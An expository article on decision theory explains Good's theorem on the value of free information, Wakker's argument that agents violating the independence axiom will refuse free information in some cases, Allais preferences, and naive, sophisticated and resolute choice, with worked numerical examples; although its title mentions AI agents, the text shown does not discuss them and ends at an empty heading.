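# Why agents that violate the independence axiom may refuse free information, and what this means for AI agents with limited goals

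## Lotteries, the independence axiom and why free information normally cannot hurt

Decision theory studies how an agent (a person, a firm or a machine) should choose when it is uncertain what its options will lead to. One of its topics is the value of information, meaning what learning a fact before choosing is worth to an agent. A well-known theorem shows that free information never has negative value for standard agents, which pick the option with the highest expected utility. The theorem does not extend to agents with other kinds of preferences. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argued that any agent whose preferences violate a rule called the independence axiom will refuse free information in some situation.

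Suppose an investor can buy a share in an oil well that is equally likely to hold oil or be dry. On a scale of how good the results are for her, buying is worth 10 if there is oil and −6 if the well is dry, and not buying is worth 0. A geologist has surveyed the site and offers to tell her the result for free before she decides. She seems to have no reason to refuse, let alone to pay the geologist to keep quiet, because she could listen and then do whatever she would have done anyway. People do avoid such news, because they fear it or don't want the responsibility that comes with knowing. The narrower question in decision theory is whether refusing could make sense for an agent that has no feelings about the news itself and cares only about how the investment turns out.

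### Lotteries, mixtures and expected utility

In this literature, a lottery is a set of possible outcomes, each with a known probability. Buying the share is a lottery that yields 10 with probability 1/2 and −6 with probability 1/2. Staying out is a lottery that yields 0 for certain. These numbers are utilities, which measure how much the agent values each outcome. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of its utilities, each multiplied by its probability. Buying has an expected utility of 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × (−6) = 2, which is more than the 0 from staying out, so an agent that maximises expected utility buys.

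The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses a holiday example to show how to work out an agent's utilities from its preferences. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. The end points are arbitrary, but once they are chosen, the traveller's preferences fix Bangkok's utility. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, for example, Bangkok is at 4. Because utilities are not amounts of money, an agent can dislike financial risk and still maximise expected utility, since a second million may add less utility than the first.

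A mixture is a lottery that yields one lottery if a chance event happens and another if it does not. Wakker uses the throw of a die as the chance event. Suppose the investor receives the share in the well if the die shows a six and a sure payoff of 3 otherwise. She then holds a mixture of the two with probabilities 1/6 and 5/6, which gives her a 1/12 chance of 10, a 1/12 chance of −6 and a 5/6 chance of 3. Standard theory treats the two-stage and one-stage descriptions as the same lottery, so only the final probabilities matter.

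### The independence axiom

An agent satisfies the independence axiom if its preference between two lotteries stays the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, distinguishes several versions. XpZ denotes the mixture that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise, where 0 < p < 1. Under the strict version, an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers XpZ to YpZ, for any Z and p. A stronger version also covers indifference. It requires that the agent find X at least as good as Y exactly when it finds XpZ at least as good as YpZ. An agent indifferent between X and Y must therefore be indifferent between the two mixtures.

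The argument for the axiom is that Z seems irrelevant to the choice between the two mixtures. If the chance event fails, the agent gets Z whichever mixture it chose. If the event happens, the agent gets X or Y, and it already knows how it ranks those. Economists would not accept a similar rule for ordinary goods, because goods interact. For example, how much someone wants butter depends on whether there is bread. The prizes of a lottery cannot interact in that way, since the agent receives only one of them. According to Wakker, Edward McClennen, a philosopher who criticised the axiom in the 1980s, answered that the absence of one objection does not justify the axiom.

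People do violate the axiom. In an example from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), someone prefers $1 million for certain to a 1/2 chance of $3 million, because she does not want to risk ending up with nothing. She also prefers a 1/3 chance of $3 million to a 2/3 chance of $1 million, since she may end up with nothing either way and the larger prize looks worth the extra risk. But the second pair of lotteries is the first pair with each member mixed, in the proportion 2/3 to 1/3, with a third lottery that pays nothing. No assignment of utilities fits both preferences. If the utility of nothing is 0, her first preference means that $1 million has more than half the utility of $3 million, and her second means that it has less than half. The best-known case of this kind comes from the French economist Maurice Allais in 1953, and many people, asked about his lotteries, report preferences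 that violate the axiom.

Violations that involve indifference look milder. Suppose an agent is indifferent between 0 for certain and an even chance of 10 or −10. Mixing each half-and-half with a sure 4 gives an even chance of 0 or 4, and a lottery that yields 4 half the time, 10 a quarter of the time and −10 a quarter of the time. Both mixtures have an expected utility of 2, and the stronger version of the axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between them. If it prefers either one, it violates independence without reversing a strict preference. An agent may also prefer X to Y but be indifferent between their mixtures, which breaks the strict version. These violations matter for agents that accept anything above an expected-value threshold.

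Expected utility requires three conditions besides independence. The agent must be able to compare any two lotteries (completeness), its preferences must not go in circles (transitivity), and they must satisfy continuity. In Gustafsson's formulation of continuity, if an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse. With utilities of 10, 0 and −1,000 for X, Y and Z, the mixture is better than Y when the chance of Z is below 1 in 101. Someone who would not accept any chance of sudden death, however small, for a second candy bar violates continuity. Many people think at first that they would refuse any such risk for a small sum of money, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.

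An agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if one can assign utilities to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The result is named after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the modern theory in 1944, although their book never stated independence explicitly. According to *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (Fishburn and Wakker, 1995), this omission caused great confusion until Malinvaud cleared it up in 1952. By then, Jacob Marschak, John Nash and others had recognised the condition and published it. Expected utility also implies the version of independence that covers indifference, so a complete, transitive and continuous agent that satisfies the strict version everywhere must satisfy this one too, which will matter for the milder violations.

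### What makes information free

Free information is a signal that changes only the agent's probabilities, not its options or the values of the outcomes. Ahmed and Salow specify in *Don't Look Now* that getting it must also take no money or time and involve no lost opportunities. Checking a tax return with every accountant in town would not count, because it takes time and money.

Information is also not free if learning it spoils the outcomes themselves. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, give the example of a friend who offers to reveal the end of the novel one is reading, or the details of one's own surprise party. Wakker treats fear of bad news and the effort of taking it in similarly, including them in the description of the outcomes where they matter. Wheeler summarises the general reply as Bayesian lore, on which every apparent exception to the rule "never turn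 down free information" involves a hidden downside to learning. One could use this reply to explain away any refusal, so it has content only if one first fixes what the agent cares about and then asks whether the signal affects it.

The value of information is how much better or worse the agent rates choosing after the signal than choosing without it. The agent makes this comparison ex ante, before the signal arrives, and may still regret receiving the signal ex post. Information aversion is a strict preference for choosing without a free signal.

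### Good's theorem

The British statistician I. J. Good published the standard result in his 1967 note "On the Principle of Total Evidence". He proved that an agent that maximises expected utility can expect at least as much utility from choosing after seeing a free signal as from choosing without it.

The proof takes a few lines. Let e stand for a possible result of the signal, Pr(e) for its probability, and EU(a | e) for the expected utility of an act a once the agent has learned e. Without the signal the agent takes the act with the highest expected utility. Call that act b. Its expected utility before the signal is the average of its expected utilities after the signal, each weighted by the probability of the result:

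EU(b) = sum over all e of Pr(e) × EU(b | e)

With the signal, the agent waits for e and then takes whichever act is best given e. Since b is still available, the best act given e is at least as good as b given e:

max EU(a | e) ≥ EU(b | e), for every e

Multiply both sides by Pr(e) and add up over all the possible results:

sum over all e of Pr(e) × max EU(a | e) ≥ EU(b)

The left side is the value of choosing after seeing the signal, and the right side is the value of choosing without seeing it, which completes the proof. The two sides are equal only if one act is best whatever the signal is. Otherwise the information has positive value.

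Ahmed and Salow compare the situation to a government that wants to maximise total income and can either impose one tax regime on the whole country or pick the best regime for each state. Choosing state by state yields at least as much income in every state, so it yields at least as much in total.

For the investor and a perfectly reliable survey, the numbers are these:

| | Oil (probability 1/2) | Dry (probability 1/2) | Average |
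|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the share | 10 | −6 | 2 |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best act in each case | 10 | 0 | 5 |

If she chooses without the information, she buys, and her expected value is 2. If she first learns whether there is oil, she buys only if there is, and her expected value is 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 0 = 5. The information is therefore worth 3. As Bradley and Steele describe the general point, an agent gets the highest of the averages by choosing blind and the average of the highest values by waiting for the information.

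Free information does not hurt the investor even if it is unreliable. Suppose the geologist is right 80% of the time, whether the well holds oil or not. After a report of oil, the investor puts the chance of oil at 0.8, and buying is worth 6.8. After a report of a dry well, buying is worth −2.8, so she stays out. Each report has probability 1/2, so choosing after the report is worth 3.4. This is 1.4 more than buying without a survey, so the information is worth 1.4. If the geologist is right only 60% of the time, buying is still worth 0.4 after a report of a dry well. She then buys after either report, as she would have without the survey, and the information is worth exactly 0.

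She may still do worse by listening. With the 80% geologist, there is a 10% chance that the well holds oil and the report wrongly says it is dry. She then stays out and misses the 10 she would have gained by buying blind. There is also a 40% chance that the report correctly warns her of a dry well and saves her 6. On average, she loses 1 from the first possibility and gains 2.4 from the second, and the difference is the 1.4 above. Good's theorem concerns this expected gain, calculated before she hears the report.

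Frank Ramsey proved the result before Good, in a 1920s manuscript that was published only as Ramsey (1990), *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, draws attention to a neglected version from 1931, and David Blackwell (1951) and Leonard Savage (1954) proved similar results. Good took his theorem to support Rudolf Carnap's principle that one should use all the evidence one has. Bradley and Steele think that he conflated this principle with a different one about gathering more evidence, which is the subject of the theorem.

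### The premises

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted claim that an informed decision is always at least as good in expectation as an uninformed one "clearly false". The proof of Good's theorem is valid, so its conclusion can fail only if a premise fails. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, made most of the premises explicit. An agent that refuses free information must fail at least one premise, but it need not be the one about independence.

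Good assumes that the agent has the same options after the signal as before, with the same results. Skyrms illustrates how this assumption can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and uses it up by lighting it to check. In the oil case, the assumption would fail if the survey damaged the well, or if another buyer took the share while the investor was listening.

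The states of the world must also be independent of the agent's acts. Whether there is oil does not depend on whether the investor buys, and her buying is no evidence about it either. Some decision theorists drop this requirement. In evidential decision theory, an agent rates an act by how good the outcomes are likely to be given that it performs the act. Skyrms uses a variation on Newcomb's problem to show that Good's theorem then fails. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has put $1 million in a closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected the agent to also take a second box containing $1,000. An evidential decision theorist who chooses without looking takes only the closed box and expects $900,000. If she may look inside first, she knows that she will take both boxes whatever she sees, because her choice can then affect only whether she gets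 the extra $1,000. Taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty, so she expects only $101,000 from looking and declines the free look.

A further assumption is that the possible signals do not overlap and that the agent can tell which one it has received. Ahmed and Salow describe a clock with 60 unmarked positions and an observer who can judge where the hand points only to within one position. If it points at 52, she learns that it points at 51, 52 or 53. Two of those three numbers are odd, so she wrongly thinks the number is probably odd. The same happens at every position. Offered a bet on "odd" and a bet on "even", each costing 60 cents and paying $1, she would buy neither before looking, but after looking she is sure to buy the losing one. She therefore has reason not to look, even though she maximises expected utility and updates her beliefs by the standard rule. Ahmed and Salow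 acknowledge that epistemologists dispute whether this is the right account of what she learns from the clock, but they argue that the supposed platitude that free information cannot hurt should not depend on the answer.

Under the standard rule for updating, an agent that learns e moves to conditional probabilities. Its new probability for a hypothesis is its old probability for the hypothesis and e together, divided by its old probability for e. The new probability therefore equals the old one on average. The investor with the 80% geologist is equally likely to end up at 0.8 or 0.2, which average to her starting 0.5. Skyrms, building on work by Paul Graves, shows that the premise can be relaxed. The agent's beliefs can change without it learning a definite proposition, as long as it now trusts the coming change. This means that its present probability for a claim, given that its later probability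 will be x, is also x.

The agent must also be certain, before the signal, that it will update in this way and then choose the best act. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then picks the worst option available. An investor who expected to behave like that would foresee buying only the dry wells, for an expected utility of −3, and would do better to buy without the information. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, notes that an agent which gives any positive probability to a failure of updating must reject free information in some situation. For example, the 60% geologist's report is worth exactly 0 to an investor who handles it perfectly, so any chance that she would misread it and wrongly stay out makes its value negative.

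Finally, the agent must maximise expected utility. The first line of the proof equates the value of an act before the signal with the average of its values after each possible result. This holds for expected utility because each outcome's contribution to the total depends only on its own utility and probability. An agent that violates independence does not value mixtures this way. It may prefer one lottery to another when it faces the two alone, but reverse that preference when each is mixed with the same third lottery, as the person with the $1 million and $3 million prizes does. What she would choose after a chance event can then differ from what she wants beforehand. This does not yet show that she would refuse information, since Good's theorem covers only agents that maximise expected utility. Wakker claims that every violation of independence leads to a refusal in some situation.

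## Wakker's argument that violating independence leads to refusing free information

Wakker built his argument on an older defence of independence, which McClennen had described and criticised in 1983. That defence holds that an agent should not care whether she chooses before or after chance settles the mixing event, because she can carry out the same plans either way. Allais disagreed, arguing that before the event an agent can reasonably consider the whole spread of possible outcomes, part of which is gone once she knows how the event turned out. Wakker added that an agent who violates independence will sometimes strictly prefer to choose before the event, and will then turn down free information that would let her choose afterwards.

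### The argument step by step

Wakker considers an agent who prefers lottery X to lottery Y, but prefers YpZ to XpZ when each is mixed with a third lottery Z. Before she chooses between the two mixtures, someone offers to tell her for free whether the mixing event has happened.

1. If she accepts the news and the event did not happen, she gets Z and has nothing left to choose.
2. If she accepts the news and the event did happen, she has to choose between X and Y. She prefers X, so she takes X.
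3. She can foresee all this. Accepting the news therefore gives her X with probability p and Z otherwise, which is the mixture XpZ.
4. If she declines the news, she chooses between the mixtures as they stand and takes YpZ.
5. She prefers YpZ to XpZ, so she declines.

The agent declines the information because she has worked out what she would do with it, and she prefers the outcome she can get without it.

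Steps 2 and 3 rest on assumptions that are easy to miss. Step 2 assumes that once the event has happened, she ranks X and Y as she would if Z had never been on offer. This is consequentialism about decision trees, and defenders of non-standard preferences often reject it. Step 3 relies on the standard assumption that only the final probabilities matter, which Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, calls the principle of compound lotteries. The early writers on expected utility all accepted this principle, mostly by building it into their mathematics, and decision theorists examined it separately only much later.

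### The Allais pattern

The best-known preferences that reverse in this way are those in Allais's example. His prizes were 100 million and 500 million French francs, which later authors usually turn into $1 million and $5 million. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, set out a version with smaller prizes as a draw from a hundred numbered tickets. With the usual prizes it looks like this:

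| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe option | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, gamble | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, safe option | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Second choice, gamble | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Like the person with the $1 million and $3 million prizes, many people take the safe option in the first choice, where that option guarantees them $1 million, and the gamble in the second, where no option guarantees them anything.

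Mongin shows why this violates independence. In both choices, the agent has a 0.11 chance of holding one of the first eleven tickets. If she does, the safe option gives her $1 million for certain and the gamble gives her a 10/11 chance of $5 million. The other 89 tickets pay the same whichever option she takes, $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Each choice is therefore between the same two lotteries, both mixed with a third, and only the third differs between the choices. An agent who satisfies independence must pick the safe option both times or the gamble both times, unless she is indifferent.

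Mongin reads Allais as claiming that a rational and very prudent person could choose this way, not that people generally do. He says economists only began to treat the example mainly as an empirical refutation of expected utility in the late 1970s. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed data from 81 experiments and call the pattern fragile. It appears mostly when the prizes are large and imaginary. In one such experiment from 1989, about 44% of 236 people showed the pattern and 7% showed the reverse. Blavatskyy and colleagues also cite a later laboratory study with small prizes, in which only 5% to 8% of the subjects violated expected utility in either direction. Wakker's argument applies to anyone who has these preferences, however common they are.

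Campbell-Moore and Salow apply the argument to anyone with the Allais preferences, whatever theory explains them. Suppose such a person can find out, before choosing, whether her ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is, she faces the same options in both the first and second choices: a sure $1 million or a 10/11 chance of $5 million. She will then pick the same option in both, although without the news she would have picked different ones. If she would pick the chance of $5 million, the news makes her switch in the first choice, so she wants to avoid the news there. If she would pick the sure $1 million, she switches in the second choice and wants to avoid the news there instead.

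### A worked example

To measure how much worse off the news makes an agent, we need a theory that assigns values to lotteries without obeying independence. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak defends one called risk-weighted expected utility. The motivation is that two people can dislike the same gamble for different reasons. In Buchak's example, Alice prefers a sure $50 to a coin flip for $100 because she needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but would rather be sure of getting something. Under standard theory, we have to describe both of them as valuing extra money less and less, which is wrong about Bob.

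Buchak keeps utilities and probabilities and adds a function r for the agent's attitude to risk. One starts with the utility of the worst outcome. To this one adds the improvement from the worst outcome to the second worst, weighted by r of the chance of doing at least that well, and continues in the same way up to the best outcome. If the utilities from worst to best are u1, u2, u3 and so on, then:

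value = u1 + r(chance of at least u2) × (u2 − u1) + r(chance of at least u3) × (u3 − u2) + ...

If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. Buchak's standard example of a cautious agent has r(p) = p². This agent gives a chance of 1/2 a weight of only 1/4, so she values a coin flip between 0 and 100 at 25 instead of 50. She gives a chance of 0.99 a weight of 0.9801, and a certainty a weight of 1.

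Let this agent face the first Allais choice, and let nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. The safe option is worth 1. If she takes the gamble, the worst outcome is 0, she has a 0.99 chance of getting at least 1, and she has a 0.10 chance of getting 2. The gamble is therefore worth

0 + 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901

and she takes the safe option.

Now suppose she accepts the news and learns that her ticket is one of the first eleven. The safe option is still worth 1. The gamble now gives her 2 with probability 10/11 and 0 otherwise, so it is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, and she takes it. If she learns instead that her ticket is one of the other 89, she gets a million and has nothing to decide. Before hearing the news, she can see that accepting it will leave her with a 0.89 chance of 1, a 0.10 chance of 2 and a 0.01 chance of 0. This is the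 same as the original gamble, which she values at 0.9901. If she declines the news, she can keep the safe option, which she values at 1, so accepting would leave her worse off by 0.0099. She would even give up any sure amount of utility below 0.0099 to avoid hearing the news, because subtracting a fixed amount from every outcome lowers a lottery's value by that same amount.

Her preference reverses because squaring shrinks small chances much more than large ones. Compared with the safe option, the gamble adds a chance of a second unit of utility but puts the first unit at risk. Before the news, the chance of the second unit is 0.10, which adds 0.10², or 0.01, while the risk to the first unit subtracts 1 − 0.99², or 0.0199, so she prefers the safe option. After the news, the chance of the second unit is 10/11, which adds 0.83, while the risk to the first unit subtracts 0.17, so she prefers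 the gamble.

An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would take the gamble with or without the news, since it is worth 0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 = 1.09. The cautious agent accepts that, by this measure, she gives up 0.09 by refusing to listen. Campbell-Moore and Salow report Buchak's earlier diagnosis, which counts evidence as misleading in the practical sense if it leads the agent to an act that turns out worse than what she would otherwise have done. Here, the news has a 1% chance of costing her the million she would have kept and a 10% chance of getting her $5 million instead of $1 million. An expected utility maximiser who uses evidence correctly always finds the possible benefit at least as large as the risk of being misled, but an agent who gives extra weight to the bad cases may find the risk larger.

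An agent may refuse free information even when neither option is riskless, unlike in the first Allais choice. In *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, Ye gives an example that can be pictured as the roll of a die. One lottery pays 2 on a one, 1 on a two or three, and 0 on anything higher. The other loses 1 on a one, pays 4 on a two or three, and pays 0 on anything higher. With squared weights, the first lottery is worth about 0.28 and the second about 0.14, so the agent picks the first. If she learns that the roll was three or lower, the first is worth 1.11 and the second 1.22, so she picks the second. If the roll was higher, she gets 0 either way. Accepting the information therefore amounts to choosing the second lottery, which is worth half as much to her as the first.

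### What the argument establishes

Wakker claims only that the agent refuses free information in at least one situation, not that she refuses it often. For example, the agent with squared weights has no objection to the same news in the second Allais choice. Without the news, she takes the gamble, since 0.10² × 2 = 0.02 is more than 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121. She would also take the gamble with the news, so the news is worth 0 to her.

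She would also welcome the geologist's survey of the oil well. Buying the share blind has a worst outcome of −6 and an even chance of improving on that by 16, so she rates it at −6 + 1/4 × 16 = −2 and stays out. With a perfectly reliable survey, she has an even chance of 10 and otherwise gets 0, which she rates at 2.5. She therefore values the survey almost as highly as an expected utility maximiser does, even though the same attitude to risk makes her refuse information about one lottery draw.

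Equivalently, Wakker says, an agent who never declines free information must satisfy independence. He would like a theory of rational choice to imply that free information is always welcome, so he hopes his result will count in favour of the axiom. A reader who thinks the cautious agent's refusal makes sense will not see the result as support for independence.

As stated, the argument covers agents with two opposing strict preferences, but independence can also fail through indifference. Wakker says that this case is "analogous, but somewhat more tedious to formulate", and that any violation can be modelled with strict preferences like those in his argument. He proves neither claim. Ye partly fills this gap by considering an agent who is indifferent between X and Y but strictly prefers YpZ to XpZ. If we reduce every outcome of Y by a small enough amount, continuity ensures that she still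 strictly prefers the mixture containing the reduced Y to XpZ. If she also minds the loss, she strictly prefers X to the reduced Y, so she has the opposing strict preferences that Wakker's argument requires.

Refusal is harder to show when she strictly prefers X to Y but is indifferent between the two mixtures. Accepting and declining the news then lead to mixtures she rates equally, and Ye points out that without further assumptions the argument shows only that she is indifferent to the news. Adding a dominance principle would produce a refusal. On this principle, taking a little away from every outcome of X always makes XpZ strictly worse, so she would prefer YpZ to the mixture with the reduced X while still preferring the reduced X to Y. An agent that accepts anything above an expected-value threshold need not satisfy such a principle, so Wakker's statement about every violation remains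 unproved for that agent.

### The objections Wakker anticipated

Wakker answers three objections. One is that receiving information may change the agent's situation in ways that the argument leaves out. He replies by assuming that everything else stays equal, which is part of what makes the information free. He concedes that this assumption is "far from trivial" in practice and that people have sometimes overlooked it. But Good's theorem needs the same assumption, so the objection isn't specific to Wakker's argument.

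A more serious objection is that Wakker's argument assumes dynamic consistency, the requirement that an agent's later choices agree with what she would now want them to be. Karni and Safra showed in 1986 that this requirement is roughly equivalent to independence, so assuming it would mean assuming the conclusion. Wakker himself says that this would deprive the argument "of all force", but he replies that he assumes something weaker. The agent takes X after the news because she prefers X at that point, and she can predict this beforehand without approving of it. She might well commit to Y in advance if she could, but Wakker's set-up gives her no way to do so.

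That inability explains why she can't listen to the news and then act as if she hadn't heard it. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) treats a related case, an agent who has a set of probability distributions and judges each plan by its lowest expected value across the set. Free information can have negative value for this agent if she can't follow a plan that ignores the signal.

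The remaining objection is that people may welcome information only because it simplifies their problem. If they learn that the mixing event did not happen, for example, they have nothing left to think about. Their preference for information would then give no support to independence. Wakker answers by further assuming an idealised agent who neither likes nor dislikes analysing her options. He adds that such considerations depend on how the problem is presented, and may themselves produce violations such as the Allais pattern. Experiments give him some support: Blavatskyy and colleagues report that the pattern is more likely when people see each option as a single list of prizes and probabilities than when they see it as a compound lottery with stages. An agent whose preferences change with the presentation lacks the stable preferences between lotteries that Wakker's argument requires.

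After these answers, Wakker admits that his reasoning may look circular, because whenever an agent seems to violate independence, he can say that something else was not equal after all. For example, the Allais chooser might maximise expected utility but bitterly regret ending up with nothing after passing up a certain million. Suppose that outcome has a utility of −10, while ending up with nothing through plain bad luck has a utility of 0. In the first choice, the gamble is worth 0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.01 × (−10) = 0.99, so she takes the certain million, which is worth 1. In the second choice, there is no certain million to pass up, and she takes the gamble, which is worth 0.20 against 0.11. She shows the Allais pattern without violating independence, because "nothing" is a different outcome in the two choices.

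In the first choice, she no longer has a reason to avoid news about the tickets. If she learns that she holds one of the first eleven, she still plays safe, since the gamble is then worth only 10/11 × 2 + 1/11 × (−10), or about 0.91. In the second choice she does have a reason to refuse the news. If she learns that she holds one of the first eleven tickets, a certain million becomes available, and she would now regret passing it up. She therefore takes it. In advance, she values this plan at 0.11, which is less than the 0.20 she gets by staying ignorant. But the news isn't free information, because it changes the value of an outcome. So she no longer violates independence, and she no longer refuses free information.

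Wakker's argument is still valid, but it has limited force against someone who is willing to redescribe the outcomes after every odd choice, since they never have to admit to violating independence or refusing free information. Wakker accepts that one may therefore read his paper less as a defence of independence than as a proposal about what should count as an outcome, a utility or a piece of information. If an agent's outcomes and their values are fixed in advance, the conclusion follows because nothing can be redescribed.

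In *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"* (1989), the decision analyst Irving LaValle sympathised with the worry but assured Wakker that the argument is valid. LaValle suspected that most temptations to violate independence come from badly defined outcomes, and recommended including anticipated regret when describing outcomes. Wakker agreed in principle, but passed on the economist Mark Machina's warning that outcomes described so fully become intractable.

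### Separate mixing events and worthless news

The other two commentators questioned the set-up. Sobel, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, noticed that Wakker uses a single event to settle both mixtures. For example, one throw of a die might decide whether the agent gets Z in both XpZ and YpZ, and the news would be about that throw. Each mixture could instead have its own die. This wouldn't change the probabilities within each mixture or the agent's preference between them, but the news would then cover both throws, and she could use it to pick the mixture whose die had come up in her favor.

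Suppose that Z is better than both X and Y. If the mixtures use separate events, the informed agent gets Z when either mixture yields it, and takes X when neither does. Accepting the news therefore gives her X with probability p² and Z otherwise, which is better than XpZ and may also be better than YpZ. If it is better than both, she welcomes the news even though she violates independence.

Sobel gives no numbers, but the agent with squared weights is an example. Suppose Y is a sure 1, X is a 3/4 chance of 2 and otherwise 0, and Z is a sure 1.2. She prefers X to Y, because X is worth 9/16 × 2 = 1.125, and she likes Z best. Now suppose she chooses between two mixtures, in each of which a coin toss decides whether she gets Z, so p is 1/2. The mixture of Y and Z is worth 1 + 1/4 × 0.2 = 1.05. The mixture of X and Z gives her at least 1.2 with probability 7/8 and gives her 2 with probability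 3/8, so it is worth 49/64 × 1.2 + 9/64 × 0.8, or about 1.03. She therefore prefers the mixture with Y, although she prefers X to Y. If one coin settles both mixtures, learning the result before she chooses leaves her with the mixture of X and Z, which is worth 1.03 instead of 1.05, so she refuses the information. If each mixture has its own coin, learning both results leaves her with a 1/4 chance of X and a 3/4 chance of Z, which is worth about 1.08, so she accepts.

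An agent may still refuse free information when the options depend on separate events. In the first Allais choice, the safe option pays $1 million however its own event turns out, so news about that event is useless. If the agent learns that the gamble's event gives her the chance of $5 million, she takes the gamble. Otherwise she gets $1 million whichever option she picks. The value of choosing with the information is therefore 0.9901 again, and she refuses it.

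Sobel concluded that some ways of realising the mixtures contain no information that a violator of independence would decline, and suggested that Wakker can be read as claiming only that at least one way does. Wakker replied that he should be read that way, and pointed out that in his abstract he claimed only that such situations exist. His argument therefore shows that someone could construct a situation in which an agent who violates independence would refuse free information, but she may never encounter one.

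In the same exchange, Sobel suggested a version in which the die has already landed, nobody has told the agent the result, and she decides whether to hear it before she chooses. Her refusal is more striking in this version because she could already learn the result. Wakker liked this version, but expected some readers to object that an event that has already happened is no longer random and can't be assigned a probability. His argument works whether or not the die has already landed, as long as the agent's probabilities are the same.

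David Kelsey, an economist at the Australian National University, argued that the news has "no value whatsoever" to an expected utility maximiser. She ranks X and Y in the same order as XpZ and YpZ, so she makes the same choice whether or not she knows that the event has happened. He added that Wakker's results seem to suggest that no decision rule gives new information a strictly positive value, but an expected utility maximiser does value the geologist's survey, because different reports lead her to do different things. News about a single mixing event can't change what she does, since she has a choice to make only if the event happens, and she can already work out what she would want in that case. Wakker replied that information may be irrelevant, as it is for an expected utility maximiser in his example. His principle is that free information is never bad, which allows for news that is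 worth nothing.

Kelsey was more troubled by the case of someone who may carry a gene that will kill her at about 40, and who could take a test to find out. She might refuse the test because she doesn't want to spend the years until then knowing she will die, even if knowing would not change what she can do. Kelsey asked whether this refusal is irrational, as Wakker's argument seems to require. Wakker thought the person should be indifferent to the test if knowing the result affected neither her actions nor her utilities, but suspected that in Kelsey's story the utilities do change once she knows. If so, the test is not free information, and her refusal is not evidence about independence.

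Kelsey also wondered whether an agent that never refuses free information must have complete and transitive preferences over lotteries. Wakker guessed that it need not, because an agent could prefer a decision problem with more information to the same problem with less and still violate completeness or transitivity elsewhere. He did not work this out formally. In the 1988 paper he assumes completeness, transitivity and continuity, and welcoming all free information is supposed to add only independence.

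## Whether the argument depends on how the agent chooses over time

In Wakker's argument, the agent predicts what she would choose after hearing the news and treats that choice as fixed. Campbell-Moore and Salow point out that Wakker and Buchak both assume agents make decisions over time in this way. Another agent could have the same preferences between lotteries but handle her later choices differently, and so have no reason to refuse the news.

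### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

A plan specifies what the agent will do at every point where it may have to choose. In the first Allais choice, for example, one plan is to listen to the news about the tickets and then take the safe option whatever the news is.

A naive agent picks the plan whose overall lottery she likes best and takes its first step, without asking whether she will carry out the rest. At her next choice, she plans again. A sophisticated agent starts from the last choice she might face, predicts what she would do there, and works backwards, so she considers only plans she would carry out. Wakker's agent is sophisticated. A resolute agent picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it, even at points where she would choose differently if she had not adopted it. McClennen developed the theory of resolute choice in a 1990 book.

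In the first Allais choice, the cautious agent who squares probabilities values the safe option at 1 and the gamble at 0.9901. But she would prefer the gamble if she knew that her ticket was one of the first eleven.

If she is naive, she thinks a plan to play safe is worth 1 whether or not she hears the news first. She is therefore indifferent to the news, and even the smallest reward would persuade her to listen. But if she then learns that she holds one of the first eleven tickets, she makes a new plan and gambles. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this and declines the news. If she is resolute, she can safely listen, because she will take the safe option whatever she hears.

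| | What she does if she hears that her ticket is one of the first eleven | Value of listening, given what she will really do | Attitude to the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Gambles | 0.9901 | Indifferent |
| Sophisticated | Gambles | 0.9901 | Refuses |
| Resolute | Plays safe | 1 | Indifferent |

Only the sophisticated agent refuses, although the news would do the naive agent just as much harm.

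A resolute agent never has a reason to refuse free information. For any option she could choose without the signal, she can plan to take that option whatever the signal turns out to be, and this plan gives her the same lottery. Her best plan with the signal is therefore at least as good as her best option without it. This reasoning resembles Good's proof, but it doesn't require her to maximise expected utility. Campbell-Moore and Salow call the result somewhat trivial, and it does rest on little more than her ability to ignore the signal.

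The sophisticated agent loses nothing by refusing the news if refusing is free. But suppose someone will tell her the news unless she pays 0.005 units of utility. She pays and ends up with 0.995 for certain, when she could have listened for free, taken the safe option and had 1 for certain. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* uses the term "money pump" for an agent who knowingly pays for something she could have kept for free.

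### Hammond's result

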